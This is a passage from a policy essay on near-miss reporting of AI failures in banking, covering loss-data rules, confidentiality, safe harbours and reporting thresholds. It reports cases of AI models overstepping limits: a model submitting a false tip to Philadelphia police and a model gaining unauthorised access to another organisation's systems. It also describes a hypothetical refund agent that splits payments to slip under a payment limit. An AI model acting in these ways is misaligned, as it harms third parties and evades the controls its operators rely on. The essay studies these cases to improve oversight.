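Variant B could also be excluded. The test uses the net loss, which is the event's cost within the ten years minus what the bank got back, and the Committee counts money returned from misdirected transfers as a recovery. The event would fall below the minimum if customers eventually returned more than about 99% of the £1.8 million and the bank had no other costs. That is unlikely with 12,000 customers, but it would be quite possible if the agent had sent the same sum to three companies.

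According to the Basel Committee, a bank that overcharges customers by mistake and refunds them in the same accounting period has no operational loss, even if many customers went short of money in the meantime. If an outside supplier pays for the damage from a failure, the amount it pays is not a loss to the bank either. Loss data therefore measure harm to the bank, and can miss AI failures that harm customers or that a supplier pays to put right.

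The rules handle repeated small failures sensibly, because banks must group losses with a common root cause into one event. If an agent sent out 30 duplicate refunds a day, together worth £4,500, the losses would pass the €20,000 minimum on the fourth day.

Finding the AI failures among the recorded losses would still be difficult. The Committee sorts losses into seven main types, none of which is specific to AI. The refund fault could reasonably go under "model / system misoperation", "model errors" or "software", which belong to three different types. Losses related to climate change can also fall under several types, and the Committee suggests that banks could flag them in their records. An AI flag would be easy to add and would work equally well for near misses.

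### Where near misses survive in the Basel guidance

The idea of using near misses in bank regulation dates back to at least 2002. The Basel Committee was then designing the Advanced Measurement Approaches, under which banks would use internal assessments to set their own capital for operational risk. *The Near‐Miss Management of Operational Risk* (Muermann and Oktem, 2002) proposed that banks borrow near-miss assessment from the chemical, health and airline industries for this purpose.

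The Committee later abolished internal models for operational risk, and the standard that replaced them took effect in January 2023. A bank may still reduce its losses by learning from near misses, but it can no longer use near misses to argue for a different capital figure.

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) still lists near misses among the event data a bank typically holds, along with its own losses and, where feasible, losses at other firms. The guidance sets no minimum size or format for near misses and includes no instruction to report them to a supervisor. Banks may not follow it closely, since the Committee's 2014 review of an earlier version found that they had not adequately put several principles into practice.

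### How banks score a near miss

A bank typically enters a near miss in the same system as its losses, with the cause, the control that stopped it and an estimate of what it could have cost. Staff may then rate it on a grid of severity and likelihood to decide who should hear about it. The estimate is harder than it looks. For the blocked refunds, at least three figures are defensible:

- £1.8 million, the amount that would have gone out;
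- £180,000, if the bank expects to recover 90% of it;
- £3,600, if the bank also allows for a 2% chance that the payment limit fails.

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest. Any of the methods could work within one bank that used it consistently, but if a supervisor pooled records from 30 banks, differences between the figures could reflect the banks' methods as much as the events themselves. The first figure is the easiest to check because it needs no assumptions about recoveries or safeguards.

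Giacchero and Moretti, in *What is essential is invisible to the eye*, propose a model that ranks a financial firm's near misses by the damage they could have done, so that managers can fix the most dangerous weaknesses first. The model would rank wrong branch opening hours well below the refund batch.

Giacchero and Moretti define a near miss as an event that does no damage because of "fortunate and/or random circumstances". The blocked batch barely qualifies, since the payment limit worked as intended. Malaysia's central bank uses nearly the opposite definition, an event that controls or the firm's own actions stopped in time. If the batch had failed only because the payment network was down, it would fit the academic definition much better than the Malaysian one. A scheme meant to collect both kinds of near miss has to include both explicitly in its definition.

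### Sharing losses through ORX

Competing banks have shared sensitive information about their failures for more than 20 years through ORX, a non-profit association owned by its members. ORX began in 2002 and now includes more than 140 financial firms, according to its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026). Members submit their losses in a common format and use the pooled data to compare themselves with others.

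*Operational Risk Reporting Standards (ORRS)* (Laycock, 2011) describes how ORX protected its members' identities at the time. Banks submitted data for each country every quarter but received only regional figures in return. When a record looked odd, ORX asked the accounting firm PwC to contact the bank and pass on its answer, a role a little like NASA's in aviation reporting.

Members had to report every event with a gross loss of at least €20,000 and could choose whether to record smaller ones internally. The shared data excluded losses that had not reached the profit and loss account. Laycock's examples of exclusions include a payment sent to the wrong party while the bank still holds the missing amount in a temporary account. A bank applying these rules might therefore not have reported Variant B until it accepted that some of the money was gone, and it would never have reported the blocked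 batch.

The same standard required members to check every credit loss above €500,000 for an operational cause, and gave errors in credit-scoring models as an example. A faulty model that approves bad loans could therefore show up in the data, but one that rejects good borrowers, which may do more harm to the public, would leave no loss to report unless the bank had to pay compensation or a fine.

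The current version of ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) adds a standard list of causes, flags for risk themes and a category for industry loss events. These would help analysts trace a shared fault across banks, but the standard is still for reporting losses. ORX announced in its 2026 summary that banks had reported their lowest operational losses in five years, even though the severity of one type of event had tripled. Blocked AI errors could have risen steeply over the same years without changing either figure.

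Insurers have looked at sharing data on more than losses. *Capture and sharing of digital event data*, from the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, describes a trial of a common way to record digital events. The participants had trouble setting thresholds and evaluating possible near misses, and they named consistency as a key challenge. This is discouraging because they were volunteers working from shared definitions.

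### Malaysia's near-miss reports

Malaysia goes further than the Basel standard, the UK incident rules or the US Regulation SCI, which asks exchanges for summaries of minor disruptions. On 30 January 2026, Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, issued a policy on operational risk reporting that covers banks, insurers, payment card issuers, payment systems and firms that process card payments for shops. Skrine's *Bank Negara Malaysia issues replacement Policy Document on Operational Risk Reporting*, a law firm's summary, explains that firms must put each reportable event into one of three classes:

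| Class | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual event | The event had a financial or non-financial impact on the firm | Variant B |
| Potential event | The firm has not yet confirmed what happened | Staff see odd refunds and are still checking whether any went out |
| Near miss | Controls or the firm's own actions prevented the risk from materialising | The payment limit stops the batch |

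Firms often don't know at first whether a failure did any harm, so they can report it in the middle class and reclassify it after they investigate. They can also rate an event's non-financial impact as high, medium or low, which lets them record an event as serious even if it cost no money.

Malaysia's central bank wants to know why large losses happen and whether control failures are isolated or systematic, which is similar to the reason for collecting near-miss data on AI. It has run a central reporting system for years and told the national news agency Bernama in March 2025 that it had expanded the system to capture more data. IT's share of financial institutions' annual spending had risen from 18.7% in 2022 to 23.3% in 2024.

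Two features of the scheme make it awkward for studying AI. Firms must report events at foreign branches and subsidiaries only if the events caused financial losses, so a near miss overseas can go unreported. If one failure involves several kinds of reportable event, the firm files each separately, whereas Basel groups losses by root cause. An analyst would need to link the reports before counting failures.

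The policy covers operational risk in general, so the central bank would still need a way to identify the events that involved AI. A supervisor can require near-miss reports from a whole financial sector, as Malaysia's does, but that requirement is not evidence that the reports prevent losses.

### What other supervisors can see

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board examined how authorities monitor AI in finance. It found that many efforts were at an early stage and that missing data and a lack of standard definitions held them back. Authorities relied heavily on surveys and conversations with firms. Supervisors can use these to learn how many banks use AI agents, but they can't tell whether wider use has made the financial system more dangerous unless they also know how often agents fail.

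Two Bank of England forums might seem to fill the gap. One of them, the AI Consortium, brings together people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. At its June 2026 meeting, a working group discussed how errors at different firms could be correlated and spread slowly, and might become visible only when somebody compared the firms. The ten banks with the same faulty refund agent are an example of this problem.

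Another group proposed a four-step response to failures in novel AI systems: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. It also suggested voluntary reporting of AI systems' outputs. In the wider discussion, someone suggested that more standardised AI incident reporting could help firms learn from each other, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

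Members spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and according to the minutes their views should not be taken as a sign of future policy. Their views also differ from what firms said in the consultation on the UK incident rules, where some asked the regulators to exclude near misses. The two positions are compatible, since a firm can reasonably want to learn from others' failures without wanting to report its own within 24 hours.

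The second forum is narrower. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a group, launched in July 2026, in which the most important UK banks and market infrastructures share their experience of using advanced AI for cyber defence. The Bank publishes common themes from the discussions but sets no new expectations for firms. A bank might mention a malfunctioning security tool, but the refund agent would be outside the forum's scope.

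Supervisors have also been questioning banks directly. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), published by Reuters in October, reports that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced AI. Their questions included whether banks use Chinese technology or agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans to recover from disruption. The report relies on unnamed sources, and much of the scrutiny concerns cyberattacks.

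Conversations like these are confidential and can go into detail, so a supervisor may well hear about near misses, but not in a form it can easily count.

| Channel | What it mainly collects | Does it collect AI failures? |
|---|---|---|
| UK survey of AI in finance | Use of AI and how firms oversee it | Not systematically |
| AI Consortium | Members' views on risks and good practice | No |
| Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum | Experience of using AI for cyber defence | Not systematically |
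| US regulators' questions to banks | Use of advanced AI and ability to control it | Perhaps, but without a common format |
| UK incident forms, from March 2027 | Operational incidents above the thresholds | Yes, but not near misses, and without a field for AI |
| Malaysia's reporting system | Losses, unconfirmed events and near misses | Yes, among other operational failures |

None of these channels is designed specifically to collect AI failures from financial firms, although India's FREE-AI committee has recommended one.

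### Could banks stop and report a failing model?

Any reporting scheme depends on a bank being able to recognise an AI failure, stop it and explain it to its supervisor. A survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, is often cited for the claim that most banks cannot do this. Crosman (2026) covered the survey for American Banker in June, in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. A kill switch shuts down a model quickly.

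The headline goes well beyond the data. The Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) draws on answers from 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at banks ranging from less than $1 billion in assets under management to more than $50 billion. They were not asked whether their bank had a kill switch. The question was which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for:

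- 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators;
- 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols;
- the remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks on AI systems.

Every respondent had to name a weakest area, even at an excellent bank. Random answers would have given the first two options 50% between them, so the 72% suggests that people see these as relative weaknesses. It does not measure how many banks lack either capability. Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) blurred this distinction by describing the 34.35% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

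The sample is another reason for caution. The 230 respondents are individuals, and some may work for the same bank. The Wolters Kluwer report gives no sampling method or response rate, and the company sells compliance products, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared. But the respondents were fairly senior, with 61% at director level or above, and many worked in risk or compliance, so their judgement of where their own bank is weakest has some value.

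When respondents were asked which risk from outside AI vendors was hardest to manage, 34.82% chose ongoing monitoring and detecting changes in a model's performance, and 27.23% chose the vendor's lack of transparency. The question was another forced choice, but the answers are consistent with the patchy monitoring that firms reported in the UK survey. A bank with neither monitoring nor information from its vendor would report few near misses, however low the reporting threshold.

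A supervisor could learn more from a drill than from another survey. The supervisor could ask each bank to shut down a copy of an AI agent, record how long the shutdown took, and write the report it would have sent if the failure had been real.

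## Can firms report candidly to a supervisor that can punish them?

A bank can describe its weaknesses freely in a drill because nothing has gone wrong yet, but honesty is riskier after a real failure. A useful report on the blocked refunds would explain which update caused the fault, who approved it without a proper test and when managers first heard about it. Other banks could use those details to check their own agents but, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to help prove what the company knew and when.

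A near miss rarely gives anyone grounds to sue, since nobody lost anything. But if the same fault causes the bank to send out £1.8 million by mistake six months later, the near-miss report is evidence that the bank had a warning.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting AI incidents could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, said a well-designed database would reduce that risk, because a company that learned from reports and made improvements could show that it had acted reasonably. They may be thinking of different companies, since a report helps a bank in court if the bank then fixes the problem but hurts it if the bank does nothing. The bank's lawyers have to advise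 on whether to report before anyone knows whether the fix will work.

### Why a discount on fines may not be enough

Financial regulators already reward firms for being candid. The FCA considers how quickly and fully a firm reported a breach when it sets a fine. Since 2024, the PRA has offered discounts on fines of up to 50% to firms that give an early and full account of what happened. In the US, the SEC has counted self-reporting in a company's favour since 2001.

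Whether a discount on fines persuades a bank to report a failure depends on how likely the supervisor is to find out anyway. Suppose the failure could bring a £5 million fine. If the bank reports it, the chance of a fine is 10%, and a 50% discount brings the expected fine to £250,000. If the bank keeps quiet, the chance is 1%, and the expected fine is £50,000. Reporting is cheaper only if the discount exceeds 90%. In general, if the chance of a fine is p after a report and q after silence, the discount must exceed 1 − q/p.

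Punishing concealment helps, but in this example doubling the fine for a bank that hid the failure would lower the required discount only to 80%. The probabilities are invented, but q is likely to be low for near misses because customers don't complain about refunds that never went out. Many near misses would not justify a fine, and the bank may worry more about extra scrutiny, which a discount doesn't prevent.

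### What US banks can keep confidential

US banks have some protection against outsiders seeing what they tell supervisors. Examination reports and correspondence with supervisors are confidential supervisory information, which banks generally need permission to disclose. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, argues in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that supervision depends on candid exchanges, and that these require secrecy.

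If someone sues the bank, the supervisor can try to withhold this material under the bank examination privilege. The OCC has told litigants that the privilege belongs to the supervisor, not the bank. It would protect a near-miss report poorly because it covers opinions and recommendations but not facts. In *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency*, a 1992 appeal decision, Judge Ginsburg described how shareholders suing a bank holding company had subpoenaed examination reports and examiners' interview notes. The court in *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum* later relied on that decision to order the OCC to release the factual portions of some documents. Most of what other banks need from a near-miss report is factual, such as the update, the missed test and the limit that held.

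Courts can order the disclosure of even privileged opinions if a plaintiff shows good cause, which they decide by weighing five factors, according to Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (II)* (2022). Presnell on Privileges' *Judge Scheindlin Provides Thorough Discussion of Bank-Examination Privilege* (2013) describes how a terrorism victim's family overcame the privilege in a case against Bank of China. The judge found that the privilege covered part of the bank's communications to the OCC but ordered the bank to produce them anyway. The supervisor also does not always intervene. WBK's *Litigation Developments* describes a case in which the OCC declined to do so and the court overruled the bank's objection because the reports contained only factual information.

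Legal advice has stronger protection, but only when it goes to certain recipients. According to the law firm K&L Gates, a company that gives privileged advice to a government body usually loses the privilege against everyone. A federal statute quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* makes an exception for material submitted to banking supervisors. A bank that sent its lawyers' analysis of a near miss to a new AI incident office might therefore lose a privilege it would have kept by sending the same analysis to the OCC. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the exception to the new office.

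Supervisors can also fail to protect the information they hold. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had accessed its emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks. According to the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, US banking agencies have since promised to notify banks of any material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it.

### Confidentiality in the UK

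The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime for the FCA or PRA to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent, unless an exception applies. The restriction does not cover summaries that do not identify anyone, so the regulators could already share lessons from near misses in this form.

The Act mainly limits who besides the FCA sees a firm's report. It does not stop the FCA from using the report to open an investigation into the firm, or a court from ordering the firm to disclose its internal records to a customer who sues.

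### A cyber law with days left to run

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest US model for a protected channel. Companies that follow its rules cannot be sued for sharing cyber threat data. The law also exempts this sharing from antitrust rules and preserves legal privilege. It bars regulators from basing enforcement action against a company's lawful activities on data sent to the government.

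As of 5 December 2026, the cyber information-sharing law was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks are among the industries asking for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A bank's lawyers will be reluctant to rely on legal protections that might expire within a week.

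The law would not cover most AI malfunctions anyway, because its definitions concern threats to the security of information systems. A bank could probably share details under the law if a fraudster hid instructions in a message to make an agent issue refunds, but probably not if the agent duplicated refunds after a bad update.

### Who should receive the reports

A near-miss scheme could have banks report to the supervisor, to a public body that cannot punish them, or to an industry body. The obvious industry candidate is FS-ISAC (the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center), a non-profit through which financial firms exchange cyber threat data.

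| | Supervisor | Independent public body | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the report | Supervisory staff, and enforcement staff unless a rule keeps them out | The body's analysts, who remove names before sharing anything | The body's staff, and members as far as the sender allows |
| What it can compel | Documents, interviews and changes at the bank | Nothing, unless a law gives it powers | Nothing beyond its membership rules |
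| How lessons reach other firms | Letters to firms, published themes and new requirements | Alerts and a database of anonymous records | Alerts to members |

The supervisor has a strong claim to near-miss reports because it may need to act on them. If payment limits at ten banks block the same faulty batch, an eleventh bank with a badly set limit may be about to lose money. The supervisor could tell every bank that uses the same supplier to check its limits that afternoon, and could make a reluctant bank suspend its AI agent. If it promised to ignore what it learned, it would fail the customers it is supposed to protect. It can also demand reports from banks that would not volunteer them, and compare those reports with what it already knows about each bank.

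An independent body would probably get franker reports because it could not fine anyone. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems. A supervisor can require a bank to file a report, but it can't easily make anyone disclose that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline. An independent body could also take reports from AI suppliers that no financial supervisor oversees.

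However, the body would find it harder than NASA does to keep reports anonymous. NASA can hide a pilot's report among about 100,000 others a year. Thirty banks with eight near misses each would send in only 240 a year, and people in the industry might easily recognise the bank that nearly issued 12,000 duplicate refunds. The body could publish ranges instead of exact figures, but the reports would then be less detailed.

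An independent body would also need a rule for emergencies. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body must by law keep its investigation material confidential, but when there is a serious and continuing safety risk, it may disclose what is necessary to someone who can address that risk. A similar body for finance could first warn the supervisor about the supplier and the fault, and name the bank only if the bank failed to act.

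An industry body has the least power but could start soonest. FS-ISAC's members have exchanged warnings since 1999, and a member bank's technical staff could check its systems within hours of an alert. Banks may also tell their peers things they would not tell a public authority. But firms that don't join might never hear the warnings, members may withhold reports that would embarrass them in front of rivals, and outsiders cannot tell whether members are reporting much.

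An OCC proposal of August 2026 would let banks give trade associations confidential supervisory information for anonymous aggregation, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Each collection could last no more than three months, which would suit a single study of AI failures better than a permanent database. The disclosure restrictions do not cover records that a bank creates for its own business, as Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* explains, so under the proposal a bank could share its internal near-miss log without asking the OCC.

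I think the best arrangement would split the information between the supervisor and an independent body. A bank would promptly tell its supervisor about any danger that still exists, such as a supplier's fault that may affect others. Once it had fixed the problem, it would send the independent body a longer account of how the fault arose. The supervisor could then act without needing every admission, and the independent body would not need the power to give orders in order to learn from the account. This would cost more than a single channel, and banks would sometimes disagree with the supervisor about whether a danger was over.

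### What a safe harbour should leave out

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the firm that sent it, or to do so only in limited ways. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for AI developers, and India's FREE-AI committee recommended tolerance towards financial firms.

The narrowest version bars the supervisor from using the report itself as evidence. A broader one also excludes evidence that investigators found only because of the report. The broadest waives the penalty however the supervisor learned of the failure, as the FAA does for some pilots. The broader the promise, the more reports it should attract and the more misconduct it could excuse. For banks, a reasonable safe harbour would exclude:

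- crimes, and deliberate or reckless conduct;
- reports that are knowingly false or leave out important facts;
- reports that a bank files only after learning that an investigation has begun;
- repeats of a fault that the bank reported earlier and did not fix in a reasonable time;
- any duty to repay or compensate customers.

Without the exclusion for repeats, a safe harbour could easily protect negligent firms. A bank could set its payment limit too high in March, report it, then make the same mistake in June and September and qualify for leniency each time. The FAA's rule that a recent violation disqualifies a pilot would be too strict for banks, because a large bank may run dozens of AI agents, and the bank that looks hardest for faults would lose its protection first. It makes more sense for the supervisor to check whether the bank fixed each cause than to count its reports.

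Customers might still object. Suppose the bank reports the badly set limit in March but does not lower it, and variant B follows in September. The bank then takes back £150 from a customer who has already spent it, and the customer misses a rent payment. The March report may be the best evidence that the bank was negligent, but the customer cannot use it if the safe harbour keeps it secret. The customer had no say in this arrangement, and the lessons other banks learn from the report do not compensate them for the loss.

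One answer is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The customer's lawyer could still demand the payment system's logs, the record of who set the limit and the emails about it, and the bank would have to preserve them. The bank examination privilege already makes a similar distinction between facts and opinions. The protection would cover the staff's views on what went wrong and what they should have done, though banks may complain that this is too little. People are often reluctant to write those views down, and logs rarely contain them.

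### Three clocks in Philadelphia

A candid report may also arrive too late to be much use. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in a tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching a description, although the page contained none. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

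ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

(Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told the police.)

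The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before detection, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. A bank would have the same reason to wait, since early accounts are often wrong. A short provisional notice would avoid most of the delay after detection, and Malaysia's category for unconfirmed events shows how a financial supervisor can accept one. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip in Philadelphia was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so the delay did little damage there.

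Detection can take much longer. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a case from January in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work but missed the relevant ones. The need to gather material for METR, an outside evaluator, helped it find them in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

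A near-miss form should therefore record when the failure happened, when the bank detected it and when it first told anyone. A supervisor could then distinguish slow monitoring from slow reporting. The deadline for a safe harbour should run from when the bank knew, or should have known, about the failure. If it ran from the failure itself, a bank that found an old fault would have no reason to admit it, and if it ran only from detection, the bank could benefit from not looking. The FAA's deadline for pilots can also start when they should have known about a violation, and the same wording would work for banks.

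Anthropic's disclosures also show the limits of public reporting. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. A confidential recipient could have received the full account and checked it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

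### When the supplier holds the logs

The police had the false tip in their records, but only Anthropic had the transcript that explained it. A bank that buys its refund agent could be in the same position as the police. The bank sees 12,000 refunds hit a payment limit, while the developer may be able to see what the model did at each step and whether other customers' agents failed after the same update. The records may also be split between several companies, because, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes, the developer that trains a model is often not the company that runs it.

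Both the bank and the supplier should report. The bank knows what nearly happened to its customers and which safeguard stopped it, so it should report the event without waiting for a full explanation. The supplier should report the cause and warn every customer that uses the affected version. Overlapping reports can also be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had come from other sources.

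Financial supervisors can order a bank to report, but they often have no direct authority over its AI supplier. The UK Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, and these must report certain incidents to the regulators. Other suppliers' duties depend largely on their contracts. DORA requires contracts to include help from the supplier after an ICT incident, but a batch that a payment limit stopped may not count as one. For near misses, a contract would have to:

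- require the supplier to keep logs and records of model versions for long enough to investigate faults that come to light late (90 days would not have covered Anthropic's January case);
- require it to tell the bank promptly about faulty updates, and about similar failures at other customers without naming them;
- give the bank, its supervisor and any independent reporting body access to the relevant logs;
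- let the bank name the supplier in a report, despite any confidentiality clause;
- limit what the supplier may do with customers' personal data while it investigates.

A small bank by itself is unlikely to win these terms from a large AI developer. Supervisors could help by publishing standard clauses and expecting every bank to use them for important systems.

Banks also need to be able to discuss a supervisor's concerns with the supplier. Under current OCC rules, a bank generally needs approval before it shares what the OCC has said about a faulty agent. The August proposal would remove that requirement, but only for US-incorporated suppliers that agree to OCC examination and enforcement. Simpson Thacher expects that condition to be controversial. A developer with thousands of customers might well reject it if the only reason to accept were one bank's refund agent. The bank could then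 send the developer its own logs, but would still need approval to share the OCC's view of what went wrong.

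## Where should the reporting threshold for AI failures in finance lie?

Better contracts would help a bank find out what went wrong in a supplier's model, but the bank would still need a rule for which failures to report. Most current rules use harm as the trigger. Supervisors could add four other triggers: the harm that might have followed, the loss of a safeguard, repetition of the same fault, and an agent acting outside its authority. Firms could game all five triggers. A threshold that includes near misses also has to reflect how much work reports take to write and how many a supervisor can read.

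### Five possible triggers

Harm is the easiest trigger to check, because money that has left a bank shows up in its accounts and customers complain. A low enough threshold would cover variant B, but it would never cover the blocked batch. A firm could stay below the threshold by assuming that it will recover most of the money, or by treating one fault as several small ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes how criminals similarly split large deposits to avoid the US rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. DORA's rule on recurring incidents makes it harder for banks to split a fault in this way.

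A trigger based on potential harm would cover the blocked batch, because £1.8 million nearly went out. But almost any error could have been serious if enough other things had also gone wrong. A bank that assumed its payment limit fails only one time in 500 could value the batch at £3,600 and not report it. Supervisors could prevent this by telling firms to count the full amount that would have gone out if the last working safeguard had failed. Even then, the trigger would miss a fault that looks small at each bank but affects hundreds of them.

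Nuclear plants must report the loss of important safeguards, and banks could do the same. They would then report a payment limit that was set too high, even if no bad batch of payments ever reached it. Ortega proposes a similar trigger for frontier AI, under which a developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an event that weakens a safety claim. A trigger based on lost safeguards would miss failures that nobody built a safeguard against. A bank could also game it by listing few safeguards or by not testing the ones it has, so the supervisor would need to agree the list for each important AI agent in advance.

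Repeated failures are a sign that a fix did not work or that nobody tried one. Repetition is the best reporting trigger for small losses that add up, such as 30 duplicate refunds a day. But it misses the first occurrence, which may be the most expensive, and any fault that hits ten banks once each. A bank could also avoid reporting by defining causes so narrowly that every failure looks new, or by restarting the count whenever the supplier updates the model.

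For systems that make errors every day, such as fraud models, Gomez and colleagues suggest that an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm should trigger a report. But a bank could make later failures look normal by measuring its baseline during a bad month.

The last trigger, an agent acting outside its authority, would cover variant C, in which the agent splits refunds to get under the payment limit. It would also cover an agent that opened customer files it had no permission to read. It would miss expensive mistakes within the agent's limits. A bank could also report fewer incidents by giving its agents very broad permissions, which would make them more dangerous. Supervisors would therefore have to check that each agent's permissions fit its job.

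| Trigger | Blocked batch | Variant B | Variant C | Limit set too high, no bad batch yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | No | Yes, if the threshold is low enough | No | No |
| Potential harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule covers hazards |
| Loss of a safeguard | Yes, if testing before release counts as a safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | Not the first time | Not the first time | Not the first time | Not the first time |
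| Agent outside its authority | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |

Loss of a safeguard is the threshold with the widest coverage in these four cases. It would also generate many reports, because checks fail often in a large bank and most of those failures matter little.

### When is a report worth its cost?

A simple rule is to report an event when p × V is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the event reveals a fault other firms share, V is the loss a warning would save those firms, and c is the cost of writing and reading the report. All figures in this section are invented. If c is £2,000 and V is £1 million, the event should be reported when p exceeds 0.2%, or one in 500.

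In the refund example, suppose ten banks use the same agent and each has a payment limit that fails 2% of the time. A warning from the first bank could save the other nine an expected 9 × 0.02 × £1.8 million, or £324,000, if they all act on it in time. The report's value depends on what caused the fault, even if the event looks the same from outside and puts the same amount of money at risk. If the fault came from the supplier's update, p might be 50%, and the report would be worth £162,000. If an employee at the bank mistyped a setting, p might be 0.1%, and the report would be worth £324, far less than it cost.

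The bank that writes the report gets almost none of this benefit, which goes to the other nine. It also can't easily estimate p, because it doesn't know what is happening at the others. A usable threshold therefore has to depend on facts the bank can see, such as whether the fault arose in a supplier's product or in its own settings.

The rule also works only if somebody reads the report. Suppose 500 firms each report 200 events a year, for a total of 100,000 reports. If the supervisor has 20 analysts who can each read 1,000 reports a year, they will read 20,000 of them. Suppose too that the £2,000 cost of a report consists of £1,900 for the firm to write it and £100 for an analyst to read it. If analysts pick reports at random, each report has a one-in-five chance of being read, and the minimum p rises from 0.2% to almost 1%.

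One solution is to hire more analysts. At £100 a report, reading the other 80,000 would cost £8 million a year, which is justified if the reports are worth the £190 million firms already spend writing them. AI could also read and sort all 100,000, but someone would still have to ring the banks, question the supplier and decide whom to warn. Hospitals' experience suggests that large reporting systems fall short on this follow-up.

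Changing what firms send would be cheaper:

- **Grouped reports.** If each firm sends a quarterly return that lists faults by cause, the supervisor receives 2,000 documents a year. Each analyst has 100 to read and can spend ten times as long on each as on a single report.
- **Sampling.** If ten banks report the same fault and analysts read a random fifth of all reports, they have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. They have a 62% chance of seeing two or more, which they would need to notice that the fault is shared. For a fault that only one bank reports, the chance of seeing it at all is 20%.
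- **Tiers.** Analysts read every report of the events most likely to matter to other firms and sample the rest.

Grouping reports of the same fault loses little because they quickly become less useful. A second bank's report can turn a guess about a shared cause into a strong suspicion, but once the supervisor has warned everyone, a thirtieth report does little more than add to the count.

### What banks do when the threshold is vague

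Finance already has a very large reporting system with a low threshold. US banks and many other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. Firms filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters estimates that follow-up and amended reports add about 20% to the usual count.

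Takáts attributes excessive reporting to one-sided penalties. In the model, the government fines a bank that failed to report a transaction if prosecutors later show it was money laundering, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. If the fines are high enough, a cautious bank reports everything, and its reports no longer help investigators decide where to look. Takáts notes that US fines and reports both rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, though the fall in prosecutions could have had other causes.

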